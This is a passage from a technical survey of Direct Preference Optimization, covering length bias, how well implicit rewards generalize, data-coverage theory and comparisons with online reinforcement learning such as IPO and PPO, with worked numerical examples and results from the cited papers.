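DPO often moves probability toward responses that are longer than the typical response in the preference data. Length is a shortcut because it is easy to learn and correlates with preference, but it is not what raters mainly care about. Park, Ermon and colleagues studied this shortcut in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), using two datasets where the preferred responses were only slightly longer. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the TL;DR summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

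DPO models trained from Pythia 2.8B on each dataset, with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, produced responses about twice as long on average as those in the data. The responses were longer when β was smaller. The comparison used 256 responses sampled from each model.

A small preference for length can have a large effect even if DPO finds the best policy for its objective. Suppose each extra token adds 0.001 to the reward, so a response with 100 more tokens wins 52.5% of comparisons, and the reference model has a 2% chance of stopping after each token, which gives an average length of 50. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(0.001 × length/β) and then normalizes. Its average length is 55 tokens at β = 0.5, 99 at β = 0.1 and about 4,900 at β = 0.05.

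The example shows how dividing a weak preference by a small β can turn it into a strong one. The last figure is not a prediction, because real responses do not follow such a simple length distribution. The example also assumes that the reward keeps rising at the same rate for lengths that raters never saw, but someone who prefers an 80-token reply to a 76-token one may still dislike a 160-token reply.

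### How much of the implicit reward is length

Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on response length for models trained at β = 0.1. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward on the recorded responses, but 30% to 46% on the policies' own responses, even for models trained with a correction for length. They conclude that the implicit reward favors length mainly outside the training data.

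Part of this contrast may come from the measurement. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. When the policy generates those tokens, each adds a positive amount on average, because a KL divergence is never negative. Longer samples therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the policy has no preference for length. This effect does not apply to recorded responses, which other models or people wrote.

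Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on samples from their Pythia models, fitting each model size and checkpoint separately. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and it explained more when the KL budget was small. The measurement effect does not account for the KL result, because it should weaken near the reference model, where a token's average contribution shrinks faster than its random variation. Rafailov and colleagues suggest instead that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or little room to move away from the reference model.

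This is consistent with responses being longer at small β, because the regression measures the share of variation that length explains, not the size of its effect. A policy that has barely moved from the reference model may have learned little except length. As it drifts further, its responses can grow longer while other features also explain some of the variation.

### A correction for length

To counter the preference for length, Park and colleagues subtract a penalty α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The same derivation that leads to DPO then gives the loss

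−log σ(βm + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)).

When the preferred response is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.01 and a preferred response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the sigmoid factor in the initial gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the factor rises to 0.62.

The correction shortened responses considerably. GPT-4 judged them against the preferred responses in the data, and their win rate rose slightly on the dialogue data and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favor longer responses, a roughly unchanged win rate for shorter ones suggests that their content improved.

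Park and colleagues found larger gains when they compared runs with the same average length. Length-corrected runs at small β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than uncorrected runs at β = 0.5. But the corrected runs were also farther from the reference model. The comparison shows that a policy can improve without writing longer responses, but it doesn't show how much the correction helps at a given KL divergence.

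Length may also help explain why quality peaks early. In a standard DPO run on the dialogue data at β = 0.1, responses became almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate was highest at that point, although length and KL divergence kept increasing. A corrected run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than the standard run, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and responses almost half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that standard DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn more difficult features.

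Length is only part of the problem. In the 2.8B Pythia runs, correcting for length shifted the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline in win rate. The corrected models did worse than the standard ones in part of the range, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the correction might make overoptimization worse. The steady improvement on the dialogue data does not necessarily contradict this, because that run used a single β and ended at a much lower KL divergence than standard DPO, so it may have stopped before its peak.

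Another correction changes how the loss calculates a response's likelihood so that extra length counts for less. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter and better performance, especially on reasoning. This is further evidence that some of DPO's added length is unnecessary, but final scores do not show whether quality would still decline if the model drifted further from the reference model.

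### When correcting one shortcut changes another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting for length may redirect optimization toward other shortcuts. This can happen only if the shortcuts correlate with one another and carry some information about quality. Researchers can miss the change if they test the correction on a fixed dataset instead of on responses from the newly trained policy.

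A simplified version of their mathematical model has three features: length, confidence and quality. Under the reference model, each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learned reward is a weighted sum of all three, with weight a on length, while the true reward depends only on quality. Removing the length term changes the best policy's averages by

confidence: −a · corr(length, confidence)/β

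quality: −a · corr(length, quality)/β.

Suppose a and β are both 0.1, and length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers quality by 0.3. Longer answers in this example tend to be less confident, so rewarding length had indirectly kept confidence down.

Lamparth and colleagues define redirection very broadly, as any change in another shortcut, including a decrease. If length and confidence were positively correlated, removing the length term would reduce both, and they would still call this redirection. Whether redirection is harmful depends on the direction of the change and its effect on quality.

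They also prove that scores on a fixed dataset cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the data, rewards and correction stay the same, but changing the reference model changes whether the correction succeeds or does harm. Measuring the policies before and after the correction can show which happened, but only with a reliable measure of true quality and a list of the other shortcuts to track.

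For a practical test, they trained Llama 3.2 3B against a separate reward model using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
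| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the changes came from the penalty rather than from reinforcement learning alone. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The accuracy drop on TriviaQA was much larger than the rise in confidence, and shorter answers could reduce accuracy directly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a length penalty can do harm than that confidence replaced length as a shortcut.

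In theory, the argument and formulas above also apply to length-regularized DPO, because it has the same ideal policy as RLHF with a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues extend their classification to implicit rewards and include Park and colleagues' correction in a survey of 30 published works. They list it among five works in which true quality fell in some setting. They may have based this on the small decrease on summaries, which was not statistically significant. They found that none of the 30 works had measured enough to rule out substitution.

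Direct evidence from DPO training is weaker, since the main experiment used reinforcement learning. Substitution could explain the decline that remained in the Pythia runs after the length correction, but so could any other error the correction didn't address. A better test would be to train models using DPO with and without the length term, then compare their confidence and factual accuracy at several levels of drift.

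### Generalization to unfamiliar responses

Length is a special case of a broader problem, which is that the implicit reward may rank the recorded pairs well but rank other responses poorly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with explicit reward models built from the same language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B). They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

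On the held-out pairs, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so the two were about equal. On the other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across all tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower than the explicit model's by 3% on average and by up to 7%. It was also less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

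In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps and traced them to the wording of responses. They trained both kinds of reward on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. For UltraFeedback, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward ranked correctly.

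| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | other mathematical solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was about 10 percentage points more accurate than an explicit reward model on mathematics and code, an advantage Razin and colleagues do not explain. Unlike them, Lin and colleagues found no general gap on familiar data, but the two studies' models and training settings differ too much to identify the reason.

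### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

An explicit reward model calculates the reward from the hidden embedding h of the whole response. If training updates only this final calculation, one step on a preference pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻).

Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.9, 0.3) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.4) for "Never". Training the reward model to prefer "Yes" to "No" also raises the reward for "Sure" and lowers the reward for "Never", by amounts proportional to 1.8 and 1.6, respectively. The model generalizes correctly here because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings.

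The implicit reward instead depends on the probability of each word. If training on the same pair changes only the final layer of the language model, it raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No" and doesn't change those of "Sure" and "Never". After normalization, the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" change by the same amount, so training doesn't teach the model which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token training responses and any embeddings that stay fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen one-token responses stays at 50% throughout training.

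For longer responses, the effect can be worse than learning nothing. Each token in a training response affects each token in a new response through the similarity of their contexts, multiplied by

c = 1[same token] − p − p′ + s.

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. The terms p and p′ are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and s is the overlap between the two next-token distributions. Suppose both contexts give "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and "Certainly" 0.1. If the preferred response contains "Yes", then c is 0.42 for another "Yes" but −0.48 for "Sure". Raising the probability of "Yes" therefore lowers the implicit reward for "Sure", because the probabilities must sum to 1. An explicit reward model can give both a high score.

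In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was correct only about 2% of the time, far below chance. The experiment trained all of the models' parameters, so the problem does not require fixed embeddings. However, the test reused the same few responses across many prompts, so it shows that the preference can reverse but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

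Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that the implicit reward does worse than the explicit reward because its model must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. They trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though its language model could not generate any correct routes. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not explain the gap either, nor did training explicit rewards on the embeddings of intermediate tokens.

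The gap between the implicit reward and an explicit reward model can affect later training if developers use the implicit reward to label new responses. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO-trained Gemma 2B model that had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds of DPO raised the win rate to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labeled the new responses and to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. A single offline DPO run does not label new responses, so these results do not show how much the gap contributes to overoptimization in such a run, or whether it explains any advantage of reinforcement learning.

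## How coverage of the preference data limits what can be learned

An implicit reward that is accurate on the recorded responses may be wrong about others. How much this matters for a given policy depends on coverage, the probability that the distribution behind the data assigns to the responses the policy is likely to generate. If those responses are rare in the data, the reward can have a small average error and still be very inaccurate on them.

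### Measuring coverage

Let μ be the distribution that produced the responses in the data. The coverage coefficient of a policy π, also called its concentrability coefficient, is

C(π) = the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses y sampled from π.

The coefficient is 1 if π and μ are the same, and it grows as π moves probability to responses that μ rarely produces. For example, if μ gives three responses the probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, the coefficient grows as π moves probability to the third.

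| Policy | Coverage coefficient | KL divergence from μ |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the first response | 2 | 0.7 |
| Always gives the third response | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| Gives the third response 10% of the time and the others 45% each | 10.8 | 0.4 |

The coefficient limits how much larger the reward's errors can be on the policy's responses than on the data. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on responses sampled from μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error on the policy's responses is at most √C(π) · ε. If ε is 0.03, this limit is 0.04 for the policy that always gives the first response and 0.95 for the one that always gives the third. An error of 0.95 is possible because a reward that is exactly right about the first two responses and wrong by 0.95 about the third has a root-mean-square error of 0.03. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would contain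 the third response only about twice, so it would provide little evidence for correcting this error.

Estimating a new policy's average reward from old data has the same problem. The standard method is importance sampling, which multiplies each observed reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, as Jiang and Xie (2025) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. When each observation is a single decision, the number of observations needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest ratio. In the example, the third response needs about 500 times as much data as the first.

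Jiang and Xie also show that the ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a policy makes every token of a 100-token response 5% more likely than μ does, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. Coverage of whole responses can therefore be poor even when the policy has changed each token's probability only slightly.

### Why KL divergence is a weak penalty

The coverage coefficient averages the probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, which grows much more slowly. The last policy in the table is closer to μ in KL divergence than the policy that always gives the first response, but its coverage coefficient is five times as large. A KL penalty would therefore penalize the last policy less, even though the learned reward is less reliable for its responses. This is why Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization.

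The chi-squared divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient, so penalizing the divergence directly penalizes the coverage coefficient. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same β reduces this maximum factor to the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the maximum factors are about 22,000 and 11.

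Suppose the reference model is μ from the example, and the learned reward is 0 for the first two responses but mistakenly 1 for the third. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the third response 96% of the time. Its KL divergence is 6.4 nats, so the penalty is 0.64, less than the apparent reward gain of 0.96. With the chi-squared penalty added, the best policy gives the third response less than 1% of the time.

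If the third response really were excellent, however, the stronger chi-squared penalty would make the policy miss nearly all of the benefit. Huang and colleagues call this missed benefit "bias" and argue that chi-squared regularization gives a better tradeoff between bias and overoptimization. They use it in χPO, a variant of DPO.

### What the guarantees promise

Theorists judge an offline method by how many preference pairs it needs to come within a given distance of a good policy's performance. Under a single-policy guarantee, this number grows with the coverage coefficient of the policy chosen for comparison, so the learned policy nearly matches any policy that the data cover well. If the reference model produced the data, its own coefficient is 1, so the learned policy is never much worse than the reference model.

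An all-policy guarantee is much weaker. The number of pairs needed grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the learner could output, even if a good policy with a small coefficient exists. In the three-response example, the relevant coefficient for matching the first policy is 2 under a single-policy guarantee but 1,000 under an all-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues call single-policy guarantees the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning and say that the performance of DPO and PPO generally depends on all-policy coverage.

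### Why DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) separates DPO from RLHF using two coverage conditions. One of them, global coverage, requires a constant C_glo such that no policy makes any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference model does. If this holds and the implicit reward has mean squared error ε² on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C_glo · ε.

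The condition is hard to meet with a C_glo small enough to be useful. If a prompt has 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less. A policy that always gives that response makes C_glo at least 10⁴⁷.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO can fail without global coverage. In a version of their counterexample, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0 to y₃. Both y₁ and y₂ have a true reward of 0, so the best policy is the reference model. If training leaves the implicit reward of both responses too low by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 each has a probability of 0.5 · exp(−0.1) = 0.452, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. Because the reference model assigns y₃ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective falls to minus infinity.

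This error lowers both rewards equally, so it does not change the DPO loss. Earlier counterexamples allowed the reward to be wrong by any amount or assumed that all raters agree. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even if the rewards of the covered responses are almost exactly right. They prove a similar result for IPO, where the policy can minimize the expected loss exactly and still have an infinite KL divergence.

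RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model gives only bounded scores. Suppose every score lies between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL penalty is zero. Its average score can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R, and therefore KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β.

RLHF therefore needs the data to cover only policies within this KL divergence of the reference model, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage. In the example, RLHF multiplies y₃'s reference probability of zero by a finite number, so y₃'s probability stays zero whatever its score.

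RLHF's advantage over DPO comes from sampling new responses from the policy, which lets it measure the reverse KL divergence on those responses. The reward model learns from the same offline pairs that DPO uses, so this advantage does not depend on new human judgements. Developers can keep the reward model's scores bounded by clipping or normalizing them, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound on unseen responses.

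Real language models never give a response exactly zero probability, so the failure is less severe in practice. If the reference probability of y₃ were 10⁻⁴⁷, the DPO policy in the example would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and the penalty at β = 0.1 would lower its objective by about 1. RLHF with scores between −1 and 1 would still keep the probability of y₃ below 10⁻³⁸. The theorem shows only that a bad DPO policy can satisfy the accuracy condition, and it doesn't establish that training will find one.

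Local coverage can be a demanding condition too. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can produce a response with probability p that was roughly exp(K/p) times less likely under the reference. For K = 1 and p = 0.1, this ratio is about 22,000. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, because measuring KL divergence on the policy's own responses prevents the most extreme failures but can still let the policy rely on poorly covered responses. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee.

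### Missing information or wasteful algorithms

Overoptimization could occur because the data contain too little information for any method to succeed, or because existing methods use the data badly. Huang and colleagues give an example in which both problems appear. The table shows this example with 1,000 preference pairs.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True reward | Learned reward |
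|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First rare response | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 |
| Second rare response | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data. In that case, the true reward function and the one with the rare responses' rewards swapped fit the data equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. The next table shows the policy that DPO then produces. The reference model's average true reward is 0.25.

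| β | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe response | 4% | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Probability of the overrated response | 96% | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Average true reward | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

No method could find the best response from these data, so missing information limits how good the policy can be. But the data show that the safe response is better than the bad one, and a cautious method could use that comparison to get a reward close to 0.5. The collapse at β = 0.05 is therefore a failure of the algorithm. At this β, the probability of every response in the data also falls, much like the likelihood displacement seen in language models.

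DPO does fairly well in this example at β = 0.15, so the example alone does not show that DPO must fail. Huang and colleagues report a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails at every β. But even in the simple case, a developer could not use the preference loss to find the best β, because the harmful error concerns a response that is missing from the data.

The example also assumes that the learner guesses wrong. If it had guessed right, the policy at β = 0.05 would have averaged a reward of 0.98. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, the expected reward is 0.5, the same as always giving the safe response. Caution therefore avoids the worst outcome here but doesn't improve the average. The case for caution is probably stronger for language models, where a response far from anything in the data is more likely to be nonsense than unusually good.

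Missing information is a more serious obstacle if raters' preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Without numerical rewards, a natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems where the data cover such a policy well, with no response more than twice as likely under the policy as in the data. They prove that every algorithm falls short of the goal by a fixed amount on at least one of the two problems, no matter how many preference pairs it has. Confirming that a policy meets the goal requires comparing it with every other policy, including those that the data do not cover.

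### What the theory assumes

Huang and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the model can exactly represent the best policy for the training objective. Their guarantee for a finite set of policies also includes the logarithm of the number of policies. For a model with 1 billion 16-bit weights, that logarithm could be about 11 billion, while the Pythia runs used fewer than 100,000 preference pairs. The guarantee is therefore useful for comparing how methods depend on coverage, but not for predicting how many pairs a real run needs.

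The theory also requires rewards to be bounded. If the bound is R, the error guarantee of Huang and colleagues contains a factor of exp(2R), which is about 7 for R = 1 but 22,000 for R = 5. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, so the exact size of the gap is hard to estimate from the labels.

The most doubtful assumption in practice may be that the reference model produced the preference data. Barla and colleagues note that this is often false. In UltraFeedback, for example, some responses come from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities developers cannot access. The policy can then stay close to the reference model and still write responses that the data cover poorly, so a penalty based on the reference model's probabilities may not prevent such responses. Their method, PEPO, does not require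 knowing the data distribution, but its guarantee covers only the tabular setting, with finite numbers of prompts and responses and no generalization between them.

### Generalization to responses outside the data

A model may learn about a missing response from similar ones, so a response's low probability in the data does not always make its learned reward unreliable. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Only the first two appear in the data, but comparing them is enough to learn how the reward changes along the line through all three.

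Suppose the true reward is the first feature plus 10 times the second, so the three responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. (The published example swaps the two weights, which makes the first response best and contradicts the text.) If the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3 and β is 5, the best policy gives them probabilities of 11%, 26% and 64%. The two recorded responses both become less likely, as they should, because the unseen third response has a higher reward.

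Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, where 10,000 preference pairs covered only half of the responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. A second simulation used 500 responses without shared features, so data about one response gave no information about another. Here DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, even though the data contained no evidence that they were good.

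The second result is somewhat puzzling because plain gradient descent on a separate score for each response, starting from equal scores, would have made the unseen responses less likely. The increase in their probability therefore probably depends on another detail of the setup, such as the starting policy or how scores are converted to probabilities. The first simulation gives clearer evidence that shared features can make up for missing responses, although a language model's features may be less helpful than ones chosen to determine the reward exactly.

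In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied coverage in small decision problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale training on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. They varied where the best responses lay relative to the reference model and the preference data. Sampling from the current policy helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference model. When those responses were already likely, offline supervised training could work well.

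The online methods received no extra human judgements, so their advantage is further evidence that offline methods don't make full use of the data. Tajwar and colleagues also found that lowering the probability of bad responses, as DPO does, had a separate benefit, especially when the preference data differed greatly from what the reference model usually writes. Methods that only raised the probability of good responses were too slow to shift probability toward the best ones.

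Coverage is probably not the only reason online methods do better. Song and colleagues added to DPO a KL penalty measured on new samples, but the resulting method, HyPO, still performed worse than PPO. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better, which would be an advantage even if both methods covered the same responses.

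## Comparison with reward-model reinforcement learning at equal drift

Comparing finished models can be misleading, because one training run may have stopped before its peak and another long after it. Comparing runs at the same KL divergence from the reference model avoids this problem. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compare the quality that online and offline training achieve at a given KL divergence.

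Runs with equal KL divergence still differ in several ways. Online training uses more compute, which Tang and colleagues deliberately leave out of the comparison. A reward model can also make use of extra data, since developers can train it on additional preference pairs and apply it to unlabeled prompts. The KL estimate depends on the choice of prompts and the number of sampled responses.

Policies with the same KL divergence can also behave very differently. Suppose a reference model writes good, mediocre and bad summaries equally often. A policy that writes only good ones has a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.1 nats, and so does a policy that writes only bad ones. A comparison at equal KL can show which method produces better outputs, but not why.

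### The same loss with fixed and fresh responses

Tang and colleagues used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so that the main difference was where the responses came from. They left out PPO because it is unclear how to run it on fixed responses. Offline training used the recorded response pairs directly. For online training, they fitted a proxy preference model to the same pairs and used it to label new pairs of responses from the current policy.

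The experiments used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and user votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabeled all the training pairs in place of human raters. The policies and proxy models usually had 770 million parameters. The gold model also evaluated each policy by comparing its responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

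On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, in both online and offline training. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak, especially on summarization and helpfulness. Training on fresh responses therefore improved quality but did not prevent overoptimization. The proxy model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the recorded responses, which probably explains part of the decline in quality during online training.

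Tuning is unlikely to explain the online advantage. The online runs used one set of hyperparameters, based on settings that earlier work had tuned for summarization. For offline training, Tang and colleagues pooled results from several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, which gave the offline method more chances to do well at each KL value.

The gap is surprising because both methods began with the same labels, and a preference model fitted to those labels cannot contain more information about the raters than the labels do.

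### Testing explanations for the gap

Online training might do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the labeled pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Using the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where the results came much closer to those of online training.

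Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. The theorems about coverage are compatible with this result because they concern policies that already fit the data well, not how training proceeds. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses from a slightly older policy are good enough.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the recorded responses were too poor to learn from. They instead trained offline on pairs from the final online policy, labeled by the gold model, but the result was only slightly better than the fine-tuned model. They say this conflicts with the theory, which they interpret as predicting an improvement over the policy that generated the data.

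The theory actually promises less than that. IPO's ideal policy maximizes its win rate against the data-generating policy, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference model. It must score at least as well on this objective as the data-generating policy μ, so

win rate against μ ≥ 0.5 − β · KL(μ ‖ π_ref).

At β = 0.1, the guarantee is vacuous if μ has drifted by 5 nats or more. The disappointing result shows that excellent responses can make poor offline training data, but does not necessarily contradict the theory.

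Results on other datasets suggested that closeness to the reference model matters more. Offline training worked better when each pair combined a response from the fine-tuned model with one from an early online checkpoint than when it combined responses from an early and a late checkpoint. A larger difference in quality within each pair did not help by itself.

The evidence on classification accuracy is mixed. The proxy models ranked about 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies used as classifiers peaked at about 70%. The proxy models were also more accurate on the new responses from online training. These results support the idea that a separate preference model provides better information.

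A policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses did not predict the quality of the responses it wrote. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies slightly less than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate were only weakly correlated. The dataset's preferred responses became less likely in every kind of run, and their likelihood fell most in offline training.

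Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with a simple supervised loss on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but offline training was about as good on Chatbot Arena and slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, training on shuffled data from an online run also worked nearly as well as online training.

The order of the data therefore seems to matter more for losses that lower the probability of rejected responses. The squeezing effect described by Ren and Sutherland may explain this, since shuffled data contain many rejected responses to which the policy already assigns low probability. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

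The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew. The researchers tested policies with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters but kept the proxy preference model at 770 million. In offline training, a larger policy also means a larger implicit reward model, so the comparison probably favored offline training at the largest sizes. The researchers also reduced the batch size and number of steps for larger models, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

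### DPO against PPO

The IPO experiments compare sources of responses, but developers usually choose between complete methods such as DPO and PPO. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs. Their average score covers 11 benchmarks in six categories.

| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
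|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but the mean difference was only 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its mean advantage of 2.3 points on safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. Data mattered much more than method, since DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

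*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found larger differences. It also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current model, labels them and trains on the new pairs. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on dialogue and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on programming.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
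|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, human judges preferred PPO's response to DPO's in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, with ties in the rest. On the programming tasks, PPO received its reward from running test cases, so its advantage there does not show the benefit of a learned reward model. Iterative DPO on APPS also used test cases to label its samples but did worse than the fine-tuned model. PPO's advantage on APPS also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved slightly fewer introductory problems than the fine-tuned model.

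PPO needed careful implementation. With a batch size of 64, a basic version solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as before training. Normalizing the advantage estimates raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model to 44.4%. For DPO, Xu and colleagues mainly tuned the batch size but also tested three values of β separately. In dialogue, these gave scores of 0.597 to 0.611, so another β within the tested range would not have closed the gap with PPO.

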